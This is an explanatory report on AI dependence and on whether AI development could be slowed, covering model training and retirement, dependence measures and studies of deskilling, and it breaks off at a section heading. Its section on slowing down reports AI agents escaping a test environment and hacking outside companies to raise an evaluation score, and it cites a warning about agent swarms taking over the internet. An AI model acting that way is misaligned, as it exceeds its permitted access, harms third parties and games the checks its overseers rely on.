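# Reducing dependence on AI, and whether AI progress could stop without losing its current benefits

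## How AI models are built, run and replaced

The AI models behind chatbots, coding assistants and automated office tools are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that determine how a program turns a user's text into a reply. A long computation, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies build these, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, and they release successors every few months. People, firms and governments are arranging more of their work around whichever model is current. Whether they could reduce this dependence, and whether developers could stop making stronger models without taking away what people already have, depends first on how models are built, run and withdrawn.

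### From training to retirement

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, began like its rivals with training, the computation that creates or changes a model's weights. The weights start out random. The computer takes a passage of text and uses the current weights to give a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It then calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The computer then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

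After this initial training, the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers fix this with further training. They show the model examples of good answers, and they also set it many tasks, grade its attempts, and adjust the weights to favour whatever scored well. Most of the recent gains in step-by-step reasoning come from training on these graded tasks. All training stops before release, and the model's knowledge stops even earlier. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, an entry in a software directory, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so the model's knowledge was already five months out of date when the model went on sale.

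Training an AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions or multiplications. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 200 times as much, to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. It labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

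When a developer releases a model, it decides who may use the weights and on what terms. Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in security or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Customers are therefore using a set of weights plus a layer of rules, and the company can change the rules without retraining the model.

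From then on, the model runs with fixed weights to answer requests or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens the customer sends and $40 per million tokens the model returns. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50.

Customers and developers also surround the model with scaffolding, the software (tools, memory, instructions) that lets it do more without retraining. A model with no scaffolding can only return text. With a web browser, a place to keep notes and permission to run code, the same model can work through a task over several hours. How long a model reasons before it answers is also a setting chosen at the time of use. Epoch AI's records include Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, with no reasoning and with reasoning allowances of 32,000, 64,000 and 120,000 tokens. A model can therefore become more useful after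 its training ends, which matters a good deal for what would be lost if training stopped.

Finally, the developer retires the model, which for a closed product means switching off access. TrustList reports that Anthropic will retire Fable 5.2 no sooner than 9 November 2027, one year after its release. A firm that builds on the model in November 2026 can therefore count on at least twelve months of service, while one that starts the following August can count on about three. Anthropic may keep the model running well past that date, which is the earliest possible retirement date rather than a scheduled shutdown.

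### Why inference can go on without training

A trained model's weights are stored in a file. Running the model reads the file without changing it, the file does not wear out, and copies of it are identical. A company that stopped training new models tomorrow could therefore keep answering requests with the models it has.

Training and inference also use compute separately. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token of training text, and inference takes about two per weight for each token processed. (If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those count.) For a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, once, and a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴. The developer could serve thirty billion such replies before inference had used as much compute as training.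 Each reply needs only a small part of a data centre, while the training run needed most of one for weeks or months.

In practice, training and inference overlap. They use the same kinds of chip, the same engineers and the same budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Further training also includes a great deal of inference, because the model has to attempt a task before anyone can grade the attempt. An inspector who saw only that the chips were busy might struggle to tell which activity was under way. The two still differ in that only training changes the model's weights.

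Halting the development of more capable models would leave existing models in use unless somebody chose to switch them off. It might also free chips to run them. The capacity to run models is already growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference, the running of models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity itself grew 2.6-fold. It is harder to predict whether companies would have a commercial reason to keep running models they could no longer improve.

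### What open weights change

So far this section has assumed that the developer keeps the file of model weights to itself. When a developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can keep and run the model. For users, this matters most when a model is due to be retired. A customer of Fable 5.2 can choose between Anthropic's own platform and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic decides when the model retires. If a hospital or ministry has an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody else can retire it. Users can also retrain such a model for a special purpose, keep sensitive data in-house, or move between hosts. Epoch AI's tables show that several unrelated firms, including Fireworks, Together and Chutes, serve open-weight models from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

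Somebody has to supply the hardware for an open-weight model and maintain the system, and some licences restrict use. Open-weight models are also less capable than the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two measures do not match well, because OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also warns that developers of open models may tune them harder to the tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Still, on any of these readings, a user who switches to open weights gives up less than a year of progress.

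The permanence of open models protects users, but it also means that no one can recall a dangerous one. Anthropic has raised this concern most forcefully. According to the software developer Simon Willison, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the summer of 2026 about the risk that people would misuse open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but insisted that the company had never argued for a ban.

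### The speed of replacement

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 tests into one number per model. According to Epoch AI, each test gets an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score, and success on hard tests carries more information than success on easy ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The ECI also shares the tests' faults, including developers' habit of training models to do well on them.

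GPT-4 held the top of this index for almost a year from March 2023. No model has come close to that since.

| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets this as a sign of fiercer competition, with smaller improvements coming more often. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, the top score rises about two points in seven weeks, while the margin of error for GPT-5.5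 Pro, the leader in June 2026, spans about twelve. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and acknowledges that several models would have led for longer if it counted only statistically clear increases.

For someone who depends on a particular model, how far it falls behind over a year is more useful to know than when it loses first place. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, that model ranked 2nd of the 148 that Epoch AI tracked when it was released on 24 November 2025. By late 2026 it ranked 61st of 240, with a score of 152 against a best of 173. It scores 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while the best model now scores 100%. Anthropic itself released three successors in the six months after Opus 4.5, at intervals of 73, 70 and 42 days.

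A model can fall in the rankings without getting worse. Opus 4.5 can still do everything it could do at release, so a firm that was content with it then is worse off only by comparison. A top-ranked model may also not be good enough for a job. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two in its index, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard that it expects of an employee.

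### The argument over slowing down

Proposals to slow AI are older than any of these models, but in 2026 the people building them began to ask for a slowdown too. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused model training over the incident and later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

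A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing here means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability rises, without necessarily stopping it. The number of signatories grew quickly. The Next Web reported 1,134 in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison gives 1,324. According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

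The signatories were concerned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict well how this would affect the speed of progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

On 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to direct swarms of agents strong enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to stop racing and accept outside scrutiny. He also thought that voluntary restraint by one company would fail, so he called for common safety standards among democratic governments and negotiations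 with authoritarian ones, especially China. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement.

President Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within two days, speaking to reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. He later called the executives' warnings a hoax, and *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026) reports him saying that all the country needed was a smart president. He opposed slowing down more than he opposed rules in general. *Trump Says AI Going To Be More Good Than Bad* (dpa-AFX, 2026) quotes him as saying "we can put guardrails" and reports that he denied playing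 down the risks.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, raised a stronger objection. He wrote that a company frightened by its unreleased models can slow down on its own, without anyone's permission. He suspected that the executives wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals, and that they feared lawsuits. Amodei could reply, in the words of Axios' headline, that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped. If one company pauses, the public is protected only from that company's next model. Sacks's point still counts against firms that call for restraint but keep releasing models, and the releases continued. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight weeks after the essay, and OpenAI followed that same month with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents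 as its new frontier model.

Two questions therefore need answers while the models keep changing. How can people, firms and governments keep their reliance on AI reversible, including by slowing AI development? How much of the value of today's AI would survive if nobody ever built a more capable model?

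## What it means to depend on AI

A user depends on an AI system when losing it would leave them worse off than if they had never adopted it. A user who can go back to their old way of working would lose only the system's benefits, and so does not depend on it.

### Three levels of output

Take a team whose weekly output can be put into one number, such as reports finished or claims processed, and compare three levels of it:

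- N is what the team would produce now if it had never adopted AI.
- A is what it produces with AI.
- R is what it produces just after losing AI.

The benefit of AI is A − N, the loss from withdrawing it is A − R, and dependence is N − R. If N is 100, A is 130 and R is 80, the benefit is 30, the loss is 50 and the dependence is 20. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities in a real team.

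The loss from withdrawing AI always equals the benefit plus the dependence, because A − R = (A − N) + (N − R). A manager who switches AI off for a day and sees output drop from 130 to 80 therefore can't tell how much of the drop is dependence. It could all be lost benefit, if the team would also be producing 80 had it never adopted AI. That output is N, and she can't substitute what the team produced before adoption, because without AI it might since have hired people, trained them or bought other software. Nobody can observe N, so researchers have to estimate it from similar teams that never adopted AI, and such teams become harder to find as adoption spreads.

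R can fall below N because staff lose practice, people who knew the old method leave, or the firm cancels the software it used before. R can also exceed N, which makes dependence negative. For example, a team that learned better methods from an AI tutor keeps them after the tutor is gone.

A second measure is recovery time, the time output takes to climb from R back to N. If the team in the example climbs steadily back to 100 over ten weeks, its average shortfall is 10 a week, so it loses 100 in total, or one week's normal output. If it takes two years, it loses more than ten weeks' output, although its dependence on the first day was the same 20. A single number for output still leaves out a good deal, including quality, and some losses (a patient who dies during an outage) can't be made up later.

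### What dependence is not

Heavy use is easy to confuse with dependence, partly because researchers often call heavy use "dependence". *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines dependence as building a technology into routine work because it is useful. The researchers surveyed 119 software practitioners and mostly found dependence in this sense. Many turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues, but they generally still checked its output. Few described anything like addiction, which the researchers define as compulsive use despite harm. These findings don't show how the practitioners would manage without the model. A developer who asks it fifty questions a day does not depend on it if they could still look up the answers as fast as ever, even if they would miss it badly. A small charity that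 uses AI only once a year, to prepare its accounts, can still be dependent if it has thrown away the instructions its last treasurer left.

Overreliance differs from dependence in that it involves a mistake. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, by accepting wrong output or by handing over decisions that the user should have kept. The paper treats overreliance as a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. In one of its examples, lawyers filed a court brief with six cases that a chatbot had invented. They could presumably have found real cases by the usual means, so they overrelied on the chatbot without being dependent on it. Conversely, a bank that has dismissed its human reviewers and uses a fraud detector that is almost always right may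 be very dependent on AI while hardly overrelying on it.

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance from overdependence, a long-term pattern in which people substitute AI for their own judgment and learning. They think the two can reinforce each other but that either can arise alone. They are fairly unconcerned about narrow losses of skill, such as slower mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable. They are more worried about language models because people use them for reasoning, writing and judgment alike, and the models are not yet reliable at these.

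The usual tests of reliance can't detect dependence because they never take the AI away. In a typical experiment, people give an answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. The switch fraction is how often they change their answer to the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer, so someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. To find overreliance, researchers look at what people do when the advice is wrong.

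These tests work poorly for chatbots even when measuring overreliance, because a long conversation has no single moment of decision and an answer can be partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging by outcomes instead, counting users as overreliant if they rely on the model and fail to reach their goal. That seems to me too broad a definition of a mistake, because a patient could follow sound advice and still have bad luck.

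*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats affection for an AI companion as harmless in itself. It uses the term emotional overreliance only when use becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's autonomy, and it counts harm separately. The researchers studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and signs of harm in 10.5%. These users volunteered their chats, so the percentages may not hold for users in general.

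Nguyen and colleagues also cite research on the shutdown of another companion app, Soulmate, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and poor sleep. This grief is a harm from losing the app. To tell whether it was also dependence, we would need to know how these people would have felt had they never used the app, and some of them might have been lonelier. A user can also be fond of a companion, miss it for a week and be no worse off than before. Conversely, an accounts department may be unable to pay its suppliers without AI, even though its staff probably feel no attachment to the software.

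A firm can rely on a single supplier without depending on AI if its staff still do the work by hand often enough to stay good at it. But being able to change suppliers does not remove dependence on AI. Suppose the team in the example could switch to a rival's model within a day and produce 125. Losing its supplier would reduce its output by 5, leaving it well above the 100 it would have produced without AI, but losing every AI system would still reduce its output to 80. Any claim about dependence therefore has to specify what the user might lose. Dependence can also differ between a customer and a country. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that when many organisations in health care or infrastructure use the same system, a shared weakness can disrupt them all.

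### How experts define and rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Its category "overreliance and unsafe use" covers trusting or relying on AI, or treating it as human, in ways that lead to "emotional or material dependence" or to inappropriate relationships and expectations. The category also includes harm from using AI inappropriately in critical situations, such as a medical emergency. The study places mental enfeeblement and handing over key decisions in a different category, loss of human agency and autonomy.

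Overreliance and unsafe use came 8th when the experts chose the risks that worried them most, but only 20th of 24 by expected severity. Part of the gap may arise because every expert could choose up to three risks from the whole list, while only those who claimed relevant knowledge rated a risk's severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more salient to people outside the field, or that the severity scale omits something the experts care about. The second explanation is plausible for dependence, because the scale covers ten kinds of harm, from deaths and financial loss to privacy, but not the loss of an ability to manage without a system. The 20th place is therefore weak evidence that dependence, in the sense of N − R, matters little.

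The survey by Saeri and colleagues isn't strong evidence of danger either. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and firms took cost-effective precautions. But specialists who agree to answer a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

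One expert argued that overreliance grows silently, reinforces itself, and is extremely hard to undo once institutions have built it in. The study did not test this claim. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, also treats dependence as part of vulnerability. An organisation is considered more exposed to any AI risk, such as a cyberattack, the more its people and operations interact with or depend on AI. The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance, with a median of 4 out of 5.

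### Hard cases

Satellite navigation fits the definition well. A driver who loses it in a strange city may do worse than if she had never used it, because she no longer carries a map and has had less practice at finding her way. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) cites research that found poorer spatial memory after habitual use. She can buy a map in minutes, but her sense of direction may take longer to come back. A younger driver who has always used satellite navigation has no old skill to lose, but she can still be dependent if losing it leaves her worse off than she would have been had she never used it.

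A household that had never had electricity would own lamps and a stove that burns fuel. A modern flat may have neither, so for electricity R is far below N. Yet hardly anyone would give up electricity to avoid this. How often the supply fails determines whether dependence is worth accepting. If a system is unavailable for a share *p* of the time, average output is (1 − *p*)A + *p*R, which exceeds N as long as *p* is less than (A − N)/(A − R). For the example team that is 30/50, so AI would raise average output even if it were unavailable just under 60% of the time. This calculation assumes that extra output on good days makes up for lost output on bad ones, which isn't true in a hospital, and it ignores the output lost in switching back and forth. N can also be impossible to estimate, because after a century of electricity nobody can say what a country would look like had it never adopted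 it. For something so pervasive, withdrawal cost and recovery time are more useful measures than dependence.

A codebase that AI has written and no employee understands poses a different problem for the definition. If the AI disappears, the software keeps running and output looks fine at first, until somebody has to change the code. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of practitioners' accounts, includes a warning that missing understanding can go unnoticed until a change or an incident exposes it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) traces the idea of treating this missing understanding as a debt to the software developer Jason Gorman, who argued that teams feel its effects when they have to debug, modify or restructure the code. For software, then, output has to include repairs and changes, and R has to cover a period long enough for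 some to be needed.

Oertel and colleagues give some idea of how the gap opens. They had 35 students, academics and developers write one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chatbot, then look for errors the experimenters had planted in each. Participants wrote code much faster with the chatbot, but they checked the code they had written alone 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in it. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Each task involved a single function, so the experiment can't show how large the gap would be in a system of a million lines. For a system that size, the right comparison is a team with partial knowledge. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that developers have always worked this way on large systems, and that AI changes how fast the gap can grow and how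 hard it is to notice.

Some services could not exist without AI. Imagine a phone app that describes a street aloud to a blind user at any hour, for almost nothing. Its N is zero. If A is 50, losing the AI takes output back to zero, so the benefit and the withdrawal cost are both 50 and dependence is zero. The app depends on AI completely in the everyday sense, but losing it would only put its users back where they started, provided they had changed nothing else in their lives. If the local council had meanwhile cut its human guides because everyone had the app, losing it would leave users worse off than if it had never existed. The dependence that matters here is that of the users, and their N is not zero.

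### Depending on a system and depending on the next one

In all of these cases, people lose a system they already use. Halting the development of more capable models would not in itself take anything away. The example team would keep its model and still produce 130, just as a firm content with Claude Opus 4.5 lost nothing when newer models outranked it. Some benefits may fade without new models, but that is a separate matter from how the team would cope without AI.

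But people can also depend on AI continuing to improve. Imagine a software firm that accepts code its staff can't maintain because it expects next year's model to clean it up. If development stops, the firm loses nothing it has today, but it is stuck with the bad code and is worse off than if it had never counted on a better model. The same is true of a company that stops training junior staff because it expects AI to replace the senior ones, or that borrows against a product no current model can run. Someone who only hopes that a future model will help cure a disease might lose a great deal if development stopped, but they would be no worse off than if they had never hoped for it.

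## What studies and outages show about dependence

To show that people depend on AI, a researcher needs to compare what they produce after losing it (R) with what they would have produced if they had never adopted it (N). R is fairly easy to measure, but most of the evidence lacks a group that never used AI, from which to estimate N. Some of the evidence comes from studies of people who worked with AI and then without it. The rest comes from cases where a regulator or supplier withdrew an AI product or announced that it would.

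### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The best-known evidence of professionals losing a skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyze the video and mark anything that looks like a growth. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

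Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 AI-free examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

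When the system was on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was higher than the 22.4% found with it off, but no better than the 28.4% the doctors had found before they used AI. If these figures are taken at face value, the doctors had come to depend on a system that gave them no benefit. Budzyń and colleagues infer that in the many trials where doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, some of the unaided doctors may have been below their usual standard because they had got used to AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

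There are good reasons to doubt that AI alone explains the Polish result. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study has no data on how long they spent looking, which Zhou considers an important omission. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as they would if those early rates had been partly luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

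A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers removed it. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This is a looser measure than the Polish one, so the figures in this table can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

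| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group ended up significantly different from where it started. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference from the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Perhaps doctors pay less attention while help is regularly available and become more attentive again once it isn't. In that case R does fall below N, but recovers quickly. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the system much, since it didn't measurably help them and some doctors found its sound alerts disturbing.

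The Norwegian evidence also doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI, compared with before, was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12 (1 would mean no change). A ratio of 0.76 would lower a doctor's detection rate from 28.3% to roughly 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish fall. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That phase also came well over a year after they started, and they might have improved in the meantime even without AI. If so, their detection rate would have risen above 31.9% had they never used AI, and an unchanged score could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI held up.

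For doctors with decades of experience, the rate just before adoption is a reasonable stand-in for N, because their skill would hardly have changed in three months. The Polish study is therefore evidence of dependence in the strict sense, but only as far as the two sets of patients were comparable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the colonoscopy findings inconsistent.

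### Skills that people never acquire

A programmer who has used AI since her first day at work can depend on it without having lost a skill, because she never learned to work without it, like a young driver who has always had satellite navigation. A study that compared her with her past self would miss this dependence. She would probably need longer to learn to work without AI than a veteran, who only has to get back into practice.

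*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Anthropic of how AI affects learning. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. They all completed two coding tasks with Trio, one group with an AI assistant and the other without, and then took a quiz on it. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The gap of 17 percentage points is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. It means the AI group scored about a quarter lower, although press reports often say "17% lower".

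The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, so on average these engineers learned somewhat less without saving much time. How they used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. InfoQ reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who handed over the coding might have struggled anyway.

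If the quiz is a fair guide to what the engineers could do with Trio on their own, R was below N. But the quiz tested their understanding of only one library, soon after the tasks. An engineer who did badly might have caught up within days at a real job. Anthropic stresses instead that people need these skills to catch errors in what the AI writes. The result is somewhat more believable because Anthropic sells coding assistants and had no commercial reason to want it.

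The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests with no enforced limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. The study infers AI use from patterns in users' practice records. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those linked to the teams of two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. The study's explanation is that such contests select people who use AI alongside practice, while people who let AI do their practising fail to qualify. That fits the data, but so would a simpler explanation, that users who were losing interest in programming practised less and used AI more.

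Learning with AI can also go well. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. If that is right, dependence was negative for these trainees, meaning that training with AI left them more skilled than conventional training would have. With six doctors, though, one talented trainee could account for much of the result. Colonoscopy might plausibly differ from coding because a polyp detector points at something the trainee is already looking at and leaves her to do the rest of the examination, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole exercise.

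### Experiments with a never-assisted group

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence that R can fall below N. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Each had a control group that never got AI, so the researchers could measure N directly.

In the first experiment, 354 people recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

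This experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants could pass that test by copying the AI's answers, so more of them remained in the AI group. The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this flaw by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found that people who lost AI did worse than people who had never had it.

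So R was below N in all three, though in the better fractions experiment dependence was only about 8% of N. The causes of that 8% are less clear. The controls had just practised 11 problems by themselves, while many people in the AI group had practised very little, so part of the gap is skill that the AI group never acquired. Part of it may be lower effort, since nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, and someone who has had instant answers for ten minutes may not feel like doing fractions by hand.

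Results here also varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls. People who had ignored the AI solved 89%, well above the controls. This suggests that they were unusually able or determined, and that some of these differences come from the kind of people who chose each approach.

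Each session lasted 10 to 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would build up over a year of daily use or disappear by the next morning. Liu and colleagues note that it may build up, and they caution against applying their results to all tasks.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help in the middle of the session later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. People chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more often. People also consistently performed better with AI than without it, so a manager who sees only their assisted work can't reliably judge how well they would do if the AI went away.

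### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT, the first large withdrawal of a chatbot. It held that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Italians lost access for about four weeks. Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, economists could use records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare Italian programmers with those elsewhere in Europe.

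Estimates of the ban's effect vary a good deal. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) tracked output hour by hour. Before the ban, Italian users and the comparison group had followed much the same pattern. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that productivity fell by only 6.4% over the whole ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that experienced programmers got less routine work done, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code than before.

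The large early drop and the small average drop are compatible if most of the disruption came in the first few days, while people were looking for ways round the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* reports that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, and that programmers could get round the ban immediately. It also reports that Italian developers complained online about losing "an essential part" of their daily routine, so a tool can feel essential to people whose measured output hardly depends on it. But GitHub records are a crude measure because they count only visible activity, and a programmer who spends a day fixing one difficult fault may leave little trace.

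None of these studies shows dependence. The comparison group still had ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups measures how much output the Italians lost when ChatGPT was withdrawn. *Beyond Code* found Italian productivity back at its earlier level when the ban ended, but the Italians had ChatGPT in that earlier period too. A comparison with output before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would come closer to N, although a lot else changes in a few months. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, and few programmers can have forgotten how to code in that time, so the Italians most likely fell back to about where they would have been without it.

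### Outages and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

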